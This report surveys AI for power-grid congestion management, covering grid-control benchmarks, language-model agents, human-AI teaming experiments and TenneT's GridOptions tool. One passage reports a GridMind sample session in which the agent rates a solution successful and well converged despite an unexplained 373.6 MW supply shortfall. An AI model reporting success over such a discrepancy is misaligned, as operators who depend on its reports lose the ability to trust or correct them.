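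When nobody acts, an overload with a line already out nearly always ends in collapse. But a capable agent clears many overloads itself, so a rule based on overloads uses up its budget on those and misses the complicated failures that remain. If this holds more widely, then as software improves, simple alarms will get worse at predicting when it needs help, and an operator who relies on similar signs would have the same trouble.

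### Newer agents, mostly on small grids

The 2021 scores are old and don't set a limit on what current software can do. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) describes how the leading methods changed. The top agent in 2019 combined reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward, with imitation of examples. The top agent in 2022 used tree search in the style of AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go, and the top agent in 2023 combined reinforcement learning with hand-written rules.

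*Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) describes a controller that leaves the grid alone until conditions become hazardous. It then picks a target arrangement and reaches it through a series of smaller moves. This is closer to how an operator works than constant adjustment would be.

The grids are often still small. *Learning to Run Power Networks* uses one with 14 substations, 20 lines and five generators, the same standard grid as the first competition. It uses 1,004 simulated four-week periods and holds back a tenth of them for testing. *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control* (2026) also uses a 14-bus grid. It explains that switching is hard to scale up because the number of possible arrangements grows rapidly with the size of the grid, and a switch in one place can change flows far away.

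One way to manage a larger grid is to give the agent fewer choices. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) trained its agent on the 14-bus grid and tested it without retraining on a larger grid from the 2021 competition. The agent could only do nothing or disconnect a single line, so in the earlier example of lines A and B it could not have split a substation or ordered the 103 MW of redispatch. Such an agent may be safe and useful, but it does only a small part of an operator's job.

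A high score also wouldn't show whether operators could work with such an agent. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) accepts that learned controllers can do well on these benchmarks, but treats operators' need to audit the controllers' recommendations as a separate problem.

### Language models that call grid software

Since about 2025, researchers have also tested agents built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A language model can produce plausible but wrong numbers, so these agents pass the calculations to ordinary engineering software.

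With GridMind, a system from Argonne National Laboratory, a user types a request such as "increase the load at bus 10 to 50 MW". A language model interprets the request and chooses a tool, which computes the cheapest secure dispatch or simulates the loss of each component. Other code checks the output, and the model explains it in plain language. In *GridMind*, Jin, Kim and Kwon (2025) tested the system with five OpenAI models and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet on standard grids of up to 300 buses. On the 118-bus grid, every model solved the dispatch problem every time.

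That 100 percent mostly shows that the models could call the right tool, since conventional software did the mathematics. The second task left more to the models, which had to name the five lines whose loss would be most serious before the software calculated the worst overload that would follow. Five models gave the same list and reported a worst overload of 137 percent. GPT-5 Mini's list had one different line, and it reported 165 percent.

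Jin and colleagues had no reference answer for this task and left open which list was better. If losing the line that GPT-5 Mini added causes a 165 percent overload, the five models that agreed all missed the worst case. If it doesn't, GPT-5 Mini raised a false alarm. Agreement among the five models isn't evidence that they were right. A short conventional program that simulated every outage and sorted the results by overload could have shown which list was right.

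In a sample session in the paper, GridMind reported a successful solution for the 118-bus grid, although customers used 4,242 MW and power stations produced only 3,868 MW. It flagged the missing 373.6 MW and suggested that the software might have reported a total incorrectly, but still rated the solution's convergence as good. An operator who received this report would have to work out whether it was wrong or the grid was short of power. The session also had no congestion to resolve, because the busiest line carried about 4 percent of its limit.

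GridMind only advises operators. In Argonne National Laboratory's feature article *GridMind*, Kim says that the system "doesn't replace operators; it empowers them" and that all its numerical results and recommendations come from tested tools. According to the more careful account in the paper, however, the agents may still hallucinate in their reasoning, even when the numbers come from a solver. Such errors could affect which outages they choose as the most serious, since that choice depends partly on reasoning.

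Other systems differ in how much they do:

- **eGridGPT** also advises. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), slides from the laboratory formerly called NREL, describe an assistant that combines a language model with a simulated copy of the grid and recommends actions to operators.
- **Grid-Mind**, which has no connection with Argonne's system despite the name, studies whether the grid can accept a new power station or large customer. This is planning work and doesn't control anything. *Grid-Mind* (2026) reports that it passed 49 of 56 test scenarios.
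- **GridDebugAgent** acts, though only on a simulated grid. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) explains that it looks for overloads and bad voltages, changes something such as a generator's output, recalculates the flows and repeats until the grid is secure or it has made 50 attempts.

GridDebugAgent's loop resembles an operator's search for a remedy for line B. Connecting its output to real equipment would turn the agent from decision support into control.

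Newer benchmarks give these agents harder tests. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) tests whether they can find dangerous pairs of outages among 1,035 candidates when they may simulate only a limited number. It compares GPT-5.5 and three other language models with random choice and with simple scripts, such as one that starts with the most heavily loaded lines. GridMind's test had no such comparison. An agent that can't beat a script may still be easier to talk to, but that is a smaller benefit than finding a danger the script would miss. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) also tests agents by running their work instead of grading what they write.

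Good benchmark results would still leave gaps in safety and oversight. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) surveyed language-model agents in power systems and three other fields. They found the same weaknesses in all four, including a lack of safety guarantees under unfamiliar conditions and inadequate human oversight. They also warn that an agent working in a loop can build on its own earlier mistakes.

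### When many companies use AI

Each of these agents controlled its grid alone. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) modelled many decision-makers. This RAND working paper is the source of the finding that grid performance declined as more operators gained AI. Its "operators" are companies that generate power and companies that manage the consumption of groups of customers, not control-room staff.

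Generators in the model try to reduce their costs, and the consumption companies try to increase their revenue. Everyone pays a large penalty if total supply and demand don't match. At each step the model picks one company at random to change its output or consumption, unless a communication failure has cut that company off. The company usually makes a good choice but sometimes makes a poor one. Its chance of choosing a particular action is proportional to

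exp(T × payoff)

where a higher T makes the best action more likely.

A company with AI could choose any action, while one without AI could choose only actions close to its current one. Tapia and colleagues gave AI to 1, 3, 6, 10 or 12 companies of each type and ran each version 50 times for 1,000 steps. They measured performance as the companies' total payoff minus the penalty, so the best possible result was about zero.

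With one or three AI users of each type, the runs ended with an average total near −15,000. With more AI users, the grid improved faster at first, but a growing number of runs then fell towards a stable, much worse state at about −4.5 million. When the AI users were also limited to small changes, the total settled near −970,000. A few companies with a wide choice of changes therefore helped the grid, but many made it unstable.

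RAND's summary for general readers attributes this partly to confusion among those without AI. The working paper's explanation has more to do with the size of mistakes, and in its account the companies without AI steadied the grid. For example, one company might be able to change its output by only 10 MW at a time and another by 400 MW. The next company can easily make up for a bad choice by the first, but perhaps no single company can make up for one by the second, and the next to act may make a mistake of its own.

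Tapia and colleagues also tested three other advantages of AI: faster decisions, more reliable communications and a stronger tendency to pick the best action. None caused a similar slip. The result is therefore a warning about many actors making large, uncoordinated changes, and it would also apply to people who did the same.

The evidence is also tentative because the paper had no formal peer review and its model doesn't include overloaded lines or cascading failures, so a fall in "performance" doesn't represent a blackout. Tapia and colleagues also couldn't fully reproduce the earlier study on which they based the model. They recommend human oversight or restrictions on where companies use AI. The simulations give some support to limiting the size of each change, but they didn't test human review of the software's decisions.

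### A cold week in Europe

Another RAND study, *The use of AI for improving energy security* (van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda et al., 2024), looked at what AI might save. It used PyPSA, an open-source model of power systems, to compare several applications of AI. According to RAND, the simulation covered one bitterly cold week in Europe when heating strained the grid.

The most effective application automatically adjusted heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings. It cut average costs by around 10 percent and more than doubled energy reserves. Another moved consumption to cheaper hours, for instance by delaying a washing machine until evening. This improved reserves and smoothed demand but barely affected prices. Automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing, although van Soest and colleagues say their method may have missed benefits on the grid's side of the meter.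 Combining applications didn't necessarily improve every aspect of energy security.

The 10 percent saving comes from thermostats. Operators do not work faster or give up any decisions as a result, though figures like this are sometimes used to support claims about AI and productivity in the control room. Results from a single hard week are also weak evidence of savings over a year.

### What a simulator leaves out

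A simulator produces only the faults its builders thought of. The opponent in the L2RPN competition disconnects one power line at a time, chosen from a list of ten, and contestants can train against it. Keeping the grid running in the competition is therefore good evidence that an agent can handle familiar faults, but much weaker evidence that it could handle something like an ice storm.

L2RPN agents also see the complete state of the grid at every step, whereas a control room works with measurements that may be late, missing or wrong. They can test an action in the simulator before taking it, using the same kind of power-flow model that determines the result. A model of a real grid can contain errors, such as the wrong rating for line B.

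The simulations also don't fully represent neighbouring operators who share a grid. In their 2020 proposal for an assistant, Marot and colleagues note that several operators act on the same interconnected grid at once, and that coordination isn't always easy even when they share the same view of it. L2RPN simulates the lines in detail but has only one agent in charge, while RAND's game has many companies but no line that can overload. A realistic test of AI in neighbouring control rooms would need both detailed lines and several decision-makers.

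L2RPN ends the game when a customer loses power, whether that customer is a hospital or an empty warehouse and no matter how long the outage lasts.

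## Experiments with people: does a human with AI advice decide better?

The warnings in the L2RPN competition went to a hypothetical operator. Only experiments with people can show whether a real operator would have used them well.

The claim that people and AI work well together can mean that an operator decides better with AI advice than without it or, more strongly, that the operator with advice also decides better than the AI alone. The weaker claim is enough to justify buying the tool, but a grid company needs the stronger one to defend human approval by its results, and not only by accountability or law.

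### Two ways supervision fails

Automation bias leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the software raised no alarm, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation even though other instruments contradict it.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested students in a simulated flight task. All the students had gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students who had it missed the event about 41 percent of the time, compared with about 3 percent for students without an aid facing the same events. When the aid gave advice that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, which is a catch rate of roughly 35 percent in the joint-error formula.

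The out-of-the-loop problem takes longer to develop. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, set out the reasoning in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate because they consider people unreliable, and then leave people the tasks that they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator has to watch the automation and take over when it fails, and automation makes both jobs harder:

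- People can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour.
- Skill at controlling a process fades without practice, so an expert who only monitors may become a beginner again.
- An operator who controls a plant by hand always has a picture of its current state in mind. One who takes over suddenly has to build that picture first, usually in a hurry.
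- If the computer decides faster than a person can, or by criteria that a person can't follow, the operator can check only whether its decisions look acceptable.

As automation improves, operators get fewer chances to practise, and the failures that still reach them are the ones the designers couldn't handle.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants made route decisions in a simulated car-navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. There were five levels of help, ranging from none, through recommendations and actions that needed consent, to full automation. When the expert system then failed, people who had worked under full automation took longer to make decisions than people who had worked by hand. They had noticed the information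 on the screen about as well as the others, but understood less of what it meant. The loss was smaller among people who had kept more control. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss to the shift from actively working on a problem to passively receiving answers.

This favours human approval over supervision, since approving an action requires at least some involvement. But an operator who approves everything without thinking is processing the advice passively too. The experiment was also far shorter than the months or years over which Bainbridge expected skills to fade.

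### Beating the better of the two

The broadest test of the stronger claim is the meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pools 370 results from 106 experimental studies published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each study measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two combined. To compare results across different tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. A g of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

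| People with AI, compared with | Average effect (g) |
| --- | --- |
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| The better of the two, in tasks that involved making a decision | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, in tasks that involved creating something | +0.19 (may be zero) |

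People made better decisions with AI advice than without it, which supports the weaker claim. But on average, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, which counts against the stronger claim.

Two of the pooled experiments show the pattern. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI's advice, while the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time. People sorting pictures of birds by species were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI, which scored 73 percent by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when it is right. The people judging hotel reviews were worse than the AI and had little basis for overruling it.

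For a control room, then, a lot depends on whether operators or software are better at the particular decision, a comparison that L2RPN left out. As tools improve, one that helps the operator today could later do better alone, as Amin and colleagues' model also implied.

The meta-analysis is weaker evidence about grids than its size suggests. Most of the tasks were short, separate judgements with a known right answer, and many of the participants were online workers with no training in the subject. None of them worked alongside a colleague or were responsible for a city's power supply. The results varied widely around the averages, and the AI systems date from 2023 or earlier. Nearly all the experiments gave the person advice on the whole task. Hardly any assigned some parts to the software and others to the person in advance, although grids have worked that way for decades.

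### An inventory game with three levels of authority

A newer experiment found the opposite, and it also varied who made the final decision. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, had 69 people in a classroom play a game about stocking a shop. In each period, the player orders a product without knowing how much customers will want. Unsold stock costs money to keep, and customers who find an empty shelf don't come back for the product. Orders take time to arrive, and some never do.

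Congestion management shares some features with the game. Decisions come one after another, their effects are delayed, and a forecast can be wrong in ways that aren't visible in the numbers at first. Both also have a conventional calculation to start from. In the game, it is a standard formula from operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics, and a language model could follow or change the formula's recommendation.

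Each participant played three games based on real sales data, one under each arrangement, in random order. The scores below are on a common scale where higher is better, with 95 percent margins of error.

| Who decides | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person, advised by the formula | 0.466 ± 0.025 |
| Language model with the formula, no person | 0.482 ± 0.007 |
| Person, advised by the language model and the formula | 0.534 ± 0.020 |
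| Language model with the formula, guided by a person every four periods | 0.464 ± 0.018 |

People who made every decision with the AI's advice scored about 11 percent higher than the AI alone. This is the stronger claim, and it held even though the AI alone did at least as well as people who had only the formula, which is the situation where the meta-analysis found the largest losses. Baek and colleagues trace the gain to cases where people stepped in because the language model had misinterpreted the situation, for instance when it did not detect that an order was lost.

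The last row is relevant to Mussi and colleagues' proposal to make the operator a "director" of AI agents. In the game, people who gave the AI strategic guidance at intervals did not measurably improve its results and may have made them slightly worse. Lost orders may help explain this too, since a player who checks in every four periods has fewer chances to notice a lost order. A grid operator directing several agents would have more information than these players did, but the result is a reason to test the arrangement before adopting it.

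The average score could rise even if no player beat both the AI and their own score without it, because weak players could copy the AI while strong players ignored it. Nobody played the same game with and without the AI, so Baek and colleagues couldn't check this person by person. Instead, they proved a lower limit on the share of people who would beat both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 percent of players without the AI score 0.50 or less, the AI itself scores 0.48, and only 45 percent of players with the AI score 0.50 or less. Players were assigned to the two groups at random, so the groups are alike. At least 35 percent of people must then be able to pass 0.50 with the AI but not without it, which also puts them ahead of the AI. In the real data, the limit was between 30 and 60 percent, depending on the product.

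The experiment is also limited, because it covered three product histories, nobody played without at least the formula's advice, and the worst outcome was a lower profit in a game. It does show that the average in the meta-analysis doesn't hold in every case. People can improve the result when they notice a kind of failure that the AI doesn't detect.

### What changes after the first day

Most experiments test people who are new to the software. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 addressed how behaviour changes with repeated use. More than half of the trials were in medicine.

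They separate four effects. The table illustrates them with invented figures, in which operators without the tool make 80 good decisions in 100.

| Situation | Good decisions in 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Never had the tool | 80 |
| Using the tool for the first time | 88 |
| Using the tool after a year with it | 84 |
| Without the tool after a year with it | 75 |

The immediate effect is 88 − 80, or +8. The habituation effect, from getting used to the tool, is 84 − 88, or −4. They add up to the global effect, +4, which a grid company would want to know before buying the tool. The skilling effect is 75 − 80, or −5, and it shows what happens when the tool fails. A negative habituation effect could come from growing automation bias, or from alert fatigue, in which people stop responding to a tool that warns too often. The habituation effect can also be positive, if people gradually learn when the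 tool is reliable.

A common experimental design has the same people make some decisions with the tool and others without it. Wang and Baiocchi show that this gives biased results when behaviour changes. In the example, if the people in such a trial became as used to the tool as regular users, the trial would compare 84 with 75 and show a gain of 9, more than twice the true figure. Part of that gain would only make up for skill lost through using the tool. Their own design randomly assigns some people to have the tool throughout and some never to have it, while others start or stop using it at different times. A large control room could do this with its shifts, although a small one might not have enough operators.

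At least one study has measured a worrying loss of skill among experienced professionals after AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied specialists at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help find precancerous growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, the share in which doctors found a growth fell from 28.4 percent before its introduction to 22.4 percent in the months afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres might explain some of the fall.

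### Control-room studies

Tests in control rooms are much rarer, and the largest come from another industry. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) had 47 students run a simulated formaldehyde plant. Each student handled three faults, such as a failure of the automatic pressure control in a methanol tank, and each fault lasted 15 to 18 minutes. All the students had written procedures on the screen, and one group also had an AI panel that showed the likely cause, sometimes before the first alarm, and recommended an exact setting for the controls. The researchers recorded the students' actions, tracked their eye movements and pulse, and asked about workload and situational awareness.

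The students with AI reacted and recovered faster, set off fewer alarms, followed the correct procedure more accurately and reported a lower workload. But they had lower situational awareness, and the plant ended up in much the same condition in both groups. In the hardest scenario, when a second fault set off a flood of alarms, the AI group struggled to save the plant and to follow the AI's settings precisely.

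Abbas and colleagues are inconsistent about the AI's overall effect. They rate the group without AI higher on overall performance in their results, but rate the AI group higher in their discussion. They also report better situational awareness with the AI in their abstract, but worse in their results. The experiment provides little evidence about automation bias, because the researchers treated the AI's recommendations as the best available and so never tested whether students would catch a bad one. Students who followed the advice closely tended to perform better, as one would expect when the advice is good.

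Endsley and Kiris would have predicted faster work with a weaker grasp of the situation, so that part of the result is believable even from a small study. Abbas and colleagues cite an earlier test that also found faster work. In it, 32 graduate students used a tool for identifying nuclear plant procedures, which cut errors and decision time by 25 percent each. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes a larger experiment in a simulated control room, with 92 participants in four groups with different levels of support. Their average age was 25 and they were trained in chemical engineering, so few can have had long experience on shift.

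Abbas and colleagues also trained a model to predict, from alarms and mouse clicks, when a student was about to fail. It was 95.8 percent accurate for the alarm flood. They suggest that software could use such predictions to offer to take over, and would do so once the operator confirmed. The problem is that the takeover would then depend on confirmation from an operator who had just been predicted to fail.

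The one controlled test on a grid had a single participant. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) tested an early AI tool called ACAT in PNNL's replica of a utility control room. The participant was an expert in the field who hadn't seen the tool, the simulated 118-bus grid or its operating manual before. Over three part-days, he solved seven N-1 problems, each once with ACAT's recommendations and at least once with just the manual and his own judgement. A chest strap recorded his heart rhythm as a measure of mental effort.

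He was slower with the tool in four of the seven problems, and its effect on his solutions was mixed. At the live console, his first attempts without ACAT left some equipment outside its limits in three problems, and his attempts with it did so in two. In four problems he made larger changes to the grid with ACAT, which would cost more on a real grid. He trusted the tool less than the manual in five problems, by about one point on a five-point scale.

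His reasons were practical. ACAT identified places by bus number, but operators know substations by name, so he had to translate every recommendation. It often recommended cutting off customers, which operators treat as a last resort, and he dealt with all seven problems without cutting anyone off. He said interpreting the advice took longer than solving the problem himself, and he avoided the tool in several problems. Wenskovitch and colleagues conclude that making a tool more transparent may not be enough to earn operators' trust if its recommendations don't fit the way they work.

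In one problem, a failed transformer had overloaded other equipment, and the expert took nearly twice as long with ACAT, although he had already solved the same problem without it. Yet his solution with ACAT needed only about half as much change to the grid, so the tool may have been helping him even though he distrusted it. In another problem, he found a fully secure solution in the simulator, then decided at the live console that he could leave out one step. He was very confident, but the omission left part of the grid outside its limits. Software could run an independent check at the moment of execution, which might have caught this mistake.

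With only one participant, any of these differences could be due to chance or to his growing familiarity with the grid. Wenskovitch and colleagues presented the pilot mainly to show how to run such tests. It also alternated between trials with and without the tool, a design that Wang and Baiocchi criticise, though three days is probably too short for skills to fade.

For his master's thesis, *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) observed work in the control room of the Dutch grid company TenneT and used scenarios with its advisory tool, GridOptions, to design better ways for people and AI to share congestion management. He found operators piecing together information from many separate systems, with less time to look for the best remedy as unexpected congestion becomes more common. He explores two-way communication, in which operators can respond to the AI's proposals and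 refine them. *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support*, by Viebahn, Niforatos and Koster, develops this idea into patterns of cooperation for different time scales, since operators have more time to discuss options when planning for tomorrow than in an emergency. The next step would be to compare operators' decisions with and without these designs.

| Study | Participants | What it compared | Result |
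| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abbas and colleagues | 47 students, chemical plant | Groups with and without AI advice | Faster, less workload, lower awareness, similar final state |
| Wenskovitch and colleagues | 1 expert, simulated grid | The same problems with and without AI advice | Often slower, mostly less trust, similar security |
| Koster; Viebahn and colleagues | TenneT operators and specialists | No comparison of performance | Interface designs and guidelines |

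Across these studies, at most one person with a grid operator's expertise took part in a controlled comparison of decisions with and without AI.

AI4REALNET could improve on that. It is a European research project on grids, railways and air traffic, and its partners include RTE and TenneT. By September 2025 the project had defined 12 test scenarios and 62 indicators, according to *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report on CORDIS, the EU's research website. The tests simulate failures and cyberattacks and include measures of operators' workload and trust. The report lists methods and software but gives no results from operators. According to a presentation (AI4REALNET, 2026), the project planned to combine its separate components on a machine at RTE in April 2026, so any results with operators would be very recent.

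### What helps people use advice well

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but alone they have a poor record. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people judge product reviews and answer law-school admission questions with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. People who saw the AI's advice and its confidence did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not improve results further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. The meta-analysis also found no clear benefit from explanations.

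Explanations can help when they make an error easy to find. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023), people solved mazes with AI help. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check, people followed fewer wrong answers. In a control room, a list of the flows on every line after an action, along with the 920 MW on line B if nothing changes, is probably more useful than a paragraph on why the action makes sense, because the operator can compare the flows with limits instead of judging an argument. The list will still be wrong if the simulator has the wrong rating.

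Showing people how uncertain an AI is does more to calibrate their trust than to improve their decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), people predicted whether someone's income was above a threshold. When they could see the AI's confidence, they relied on it more where it was higher. Their accuracy barely improved, because they didn't know the answer either in the cases where the AI was unsure. An operator might do better if they know something the AI doesn't, for example because they have just spoken to a substation crew. The confidence figure also has to be accurate, and an AI can give a wrong answer with high confidence in a situation unlike its training data. Abbas and colleagues added a safeguard to their chemical-plant tool: if the exact setting recommended by one model fell outside the reasonable range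 given by a second model, the tool showed the student only the range. AI4REALNET's open-source successor, AINETUS, includes both explanations and uncertainty estimates, according to LF Energy, a foundation for open-source energy software.

Asking operators for their own judgement before showing the AI's advice counters automation bias more directly, since people can't copy an answer they haven't seen. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this design and two others, one that made people wait for the advice and one that made them ask for it. Taken together, the three designs led people to accept wrong advice less often than they did with ordinary explanations. People disliked the designs that helped them most, and the benefit went mainly to those who enjoy thinking hard. *Engaging with AI* (2025) tested six kinds of support on 108 people without medical training making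 decisions about managing diabetes. Showing the AI's confidence and written explanations improved their results, while questions that made them reflect often worsened their results because of the extra effort.

The other drawback is time. An operator who works out an answer before seeing the software's could miss the last moment to call on a slow power station, so this remedy suits planning for the next day better than responding to a live alarm. Working this way would also preserve some skill, because the operator keeps solving problems instead of only checking the software's answers.

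A milder version shows the operator several options instead of one recommendation. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues say in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* that GridOptions presents evidence for and against a range of actions, and that this reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. That is plausible because there is no single answer to accept by habit, though an operator could still get used to picking the top option. The paper offers the approach as a design principle and reports no trial of it.

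Practice is the remedy supported by the most relevant experiment. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some participants were only told that the aid could be wrong, while others saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. The second group later checked more of the relevant readings before accepting the aid's advice. A few participants still followed a false diagnosis, and 24 people are too few to establish how far the training prevents that.

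This suggests two separate exercises for a grid company. In the first, the tool gives occasional bad advice and operators practise catching it. In the second, they practise working without the tool. The PNNL expert said he couldn't trust ACAT partly because he had too little experience of how reliable it was, and the first exercise would provide that experience. Bainbridge proposed something like the second in 1983, either a short period of manual control in every shift or regular simulator sessions. She also pointed out that nobody can simulate unforeseen faults, so she wanted the training to teach general strategies as well as particular responses.

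## AI tools in use: measured gains and who makes the decision

Three part-days in a replica control room can't show how operators work with an AI tool once the novelty has gone, but regular use could. To measure a gain, a grid company also needs a baseline from before operators had the tool, such as how many overloads they left unresolved or how long they took. Companies rarely publish one. They more often report how fast the software runs or how well its plans perform in simulation, and neither measures how well operators decide when they use it.

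### How GridOptions finds a plan

Leyli-abadi and colleagues, one of whom works at TenneT, call GridOptions the first AI-based decision-support tool deployed in a transmission operator's control room. It proposes switching plans for the next day. The first version, described by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues in *GridOptions Tool*, covers nine controllable substations in part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid. Cheap land there has attracted solar parks, whose output sends power along unfamiliar paths. TenneT's operators check the next day's grid every evening, so they can wait about an hour for the tool's advice.

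The tool takes in TenneT's model of the grid and its forecasts of generation and consumption. A plan says which couplers should be open at each hour of the day, a coupler being the breaker that joins two halves of a substation. The full search works like this:

1. The software lists the possible arrangements with at most three couplers open. It drops any that would leave half a substation with fewer than two lines or transformers, or in which a single failure would cut off part of the network.
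2. It calculates the flows for every remaining arrangement at every hour, both with all equipment working and after each single failure. For speed it uses the "DC approximation", a simplified calculation that leaves out voltage differences and losses.
3. It keeps the arrangements that stay within limits for the longest stretches, and makes sure that every hour has several to choose from.
4. It treats the day as a route from hour to hour. High flows add to the cost of a route, and so does each change of arrangement. A shortest-path algorithm, like the ones in navigation apps, finds the cheapest route.
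5. It repeats the fourth step with many random sets of weights, because operators have no fixed rate for trading a safer flow against extra switching.
6. It groups the plans by the substations they use. From each group it picks the best plan for each objective, a good all-rounder and a few plans with little switching, which leaves about 20 to 30.
7. It recalculates those plans with the full simulator that TenneT's operators already use.

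An example with invented numbers shows why the weights matter. Plan P has a worst loading of 96 percent and needs four changes of arrangement, while plan Q has a worst loading of 99 percent and needs one. Suppose each percentage point adds 1 to a plan's score, each change adds 2, and the lower score wins. Q then wins by 101 to 104. If each change adds only 0.5, P wins by 98 to 99.5. Using random weights puts both plans on the list, and the operator decides whether lower loading or fewer changes matters more that evening.

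GridOptions shows the operator a table of plans without ranking them from best to worst. For each plan and hour, the table gives the highest loading in normal running, the highest loading after a failure, the number of substations to change and the number of open couplers. Yellow and red mark the values that pass a warning threshold. In an example from Viebahn and colleagues, the default plan keeps every coupler closed, and there are many hours in which a failure would overload the grid. Switching two substations in the morning would prevent this in all but one of those hours. The operator can sort the plans, look up the effect of any single failure and see which switches would move. This is about level 3 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer offers a few options and a person chooses.

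None of the seven steps uses machine learning, which Viebahn and colleagues list as a possible way to speed up later versions. The best-known AI tool in a transmission control room is therefore mainly a very large search. It is good evidence that operators can work with software that proposes remedies, but it provides little evidence of how far they can trust a learned model in an ice storm.

### What TenneT's operators use

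In the first deployment, TenneT runs the search in advance on historical days and gives operators a fixed shortlist of plans. Each evening the software only tests the shortlist against the new forecast. Computing new plans every evening took too long, and operators would have had to understand each unfamiliar plan before they could safely apply it. The developers revise the list less often, for example once a month, after going through the new plans with the operators.

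This solves a problem PNNL's expert had with ACAT, because operators learn the plans before they need them. The drawback is that on an unusual day the best plan may not be on the list, and the operator can't tell that from the table. The number of new plans a person can learn partly limits the tool, and faster computers won't change that.

Viebahn and colleagues report that relatively simple plans can often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 percent. A line at 110 percent of its limit would fall to between 88 and 99 percent, but a line at 130 percent would still be overloaded. Their baseline is the same grid with no switching, although operators already switch. They also say that the tool's plans are significantly better than the ones operators often consider. That comparison would show a gain in productivity, but they give no numbers for it. De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova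 (2025) repeat the 10 to 20 percent figure in *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control*, but the two papers share an author, so this is not independent support. De Jong and colleagues also write that grid companies' use of switching against congestion "remains minimal".

Koster watched eight TenneT operators over two half-shifts in 2025. He describes GridOptions as still at an early stage, with operators comparing its options against their own judgement. The congestion incident he recounts in most detail doesn't involve GridOptions, but it shows what a day-ahead tool like it can't do.

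An operator saw the loading of one element rise to 110 percent, although the forecast had shown no congestion. At 120 percent, he tested two switching options in the simulator, but neither worked. Redispatch would have taken too long, so he isolated a section of the grid, which removed the overload but gave up N-1 security there. Then he ordered redispatch from two producers to deal with a 50 MW surplus. While he waited, he searched several systems for the cause and found a plant that had declared zero output but was producing 70 MW.

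A plan based on the plant's declared output would also have missed the overload, however good the search. Koster's operators said forecasts run only every one to three hours and don't show why a problem will occur. In this incident, a simple program that compared declared and measured output might have helped more than a better planner. Koster suggests AI could do this kind of cross-checking.

### Better searches and faster studies

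TenneT's researchers have since improved the search. Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, found every worthwhile trade-off for one very congested day on part of the Dutch grid. With all couplers closed, the worst loading after a single failure was at least 100 percent in every hour and peaked at 144 percent.

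Up to 39,000 arrangements were available each hour, far too many to try every sequence over 24 hours. Operators want few changes, so the method divides the day into blocks and keeps one arrangement in each. With five changes and 23 possible times for them, there are 33,649 ways to divide the day. For each block, the software looks up the arrangement with the lowest worst loading. It then compares the resulting plans on four objectives: worst loading, the most couplers open at once, the number of changes, and the hours spent away from the normal arrangement. It discards any plan if another is at least as good on all four and better on at least one.

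About 164 million plans remained, but they represented only 83 trade-offs. One plan used five changes to lower the worst loading to about 80 percent, while others removed the overloads with a single change. Every plan without overloads kept the grid out of its normal arrangement all day, which operators prefer to avoid. Someone still has to decide how much that matters.

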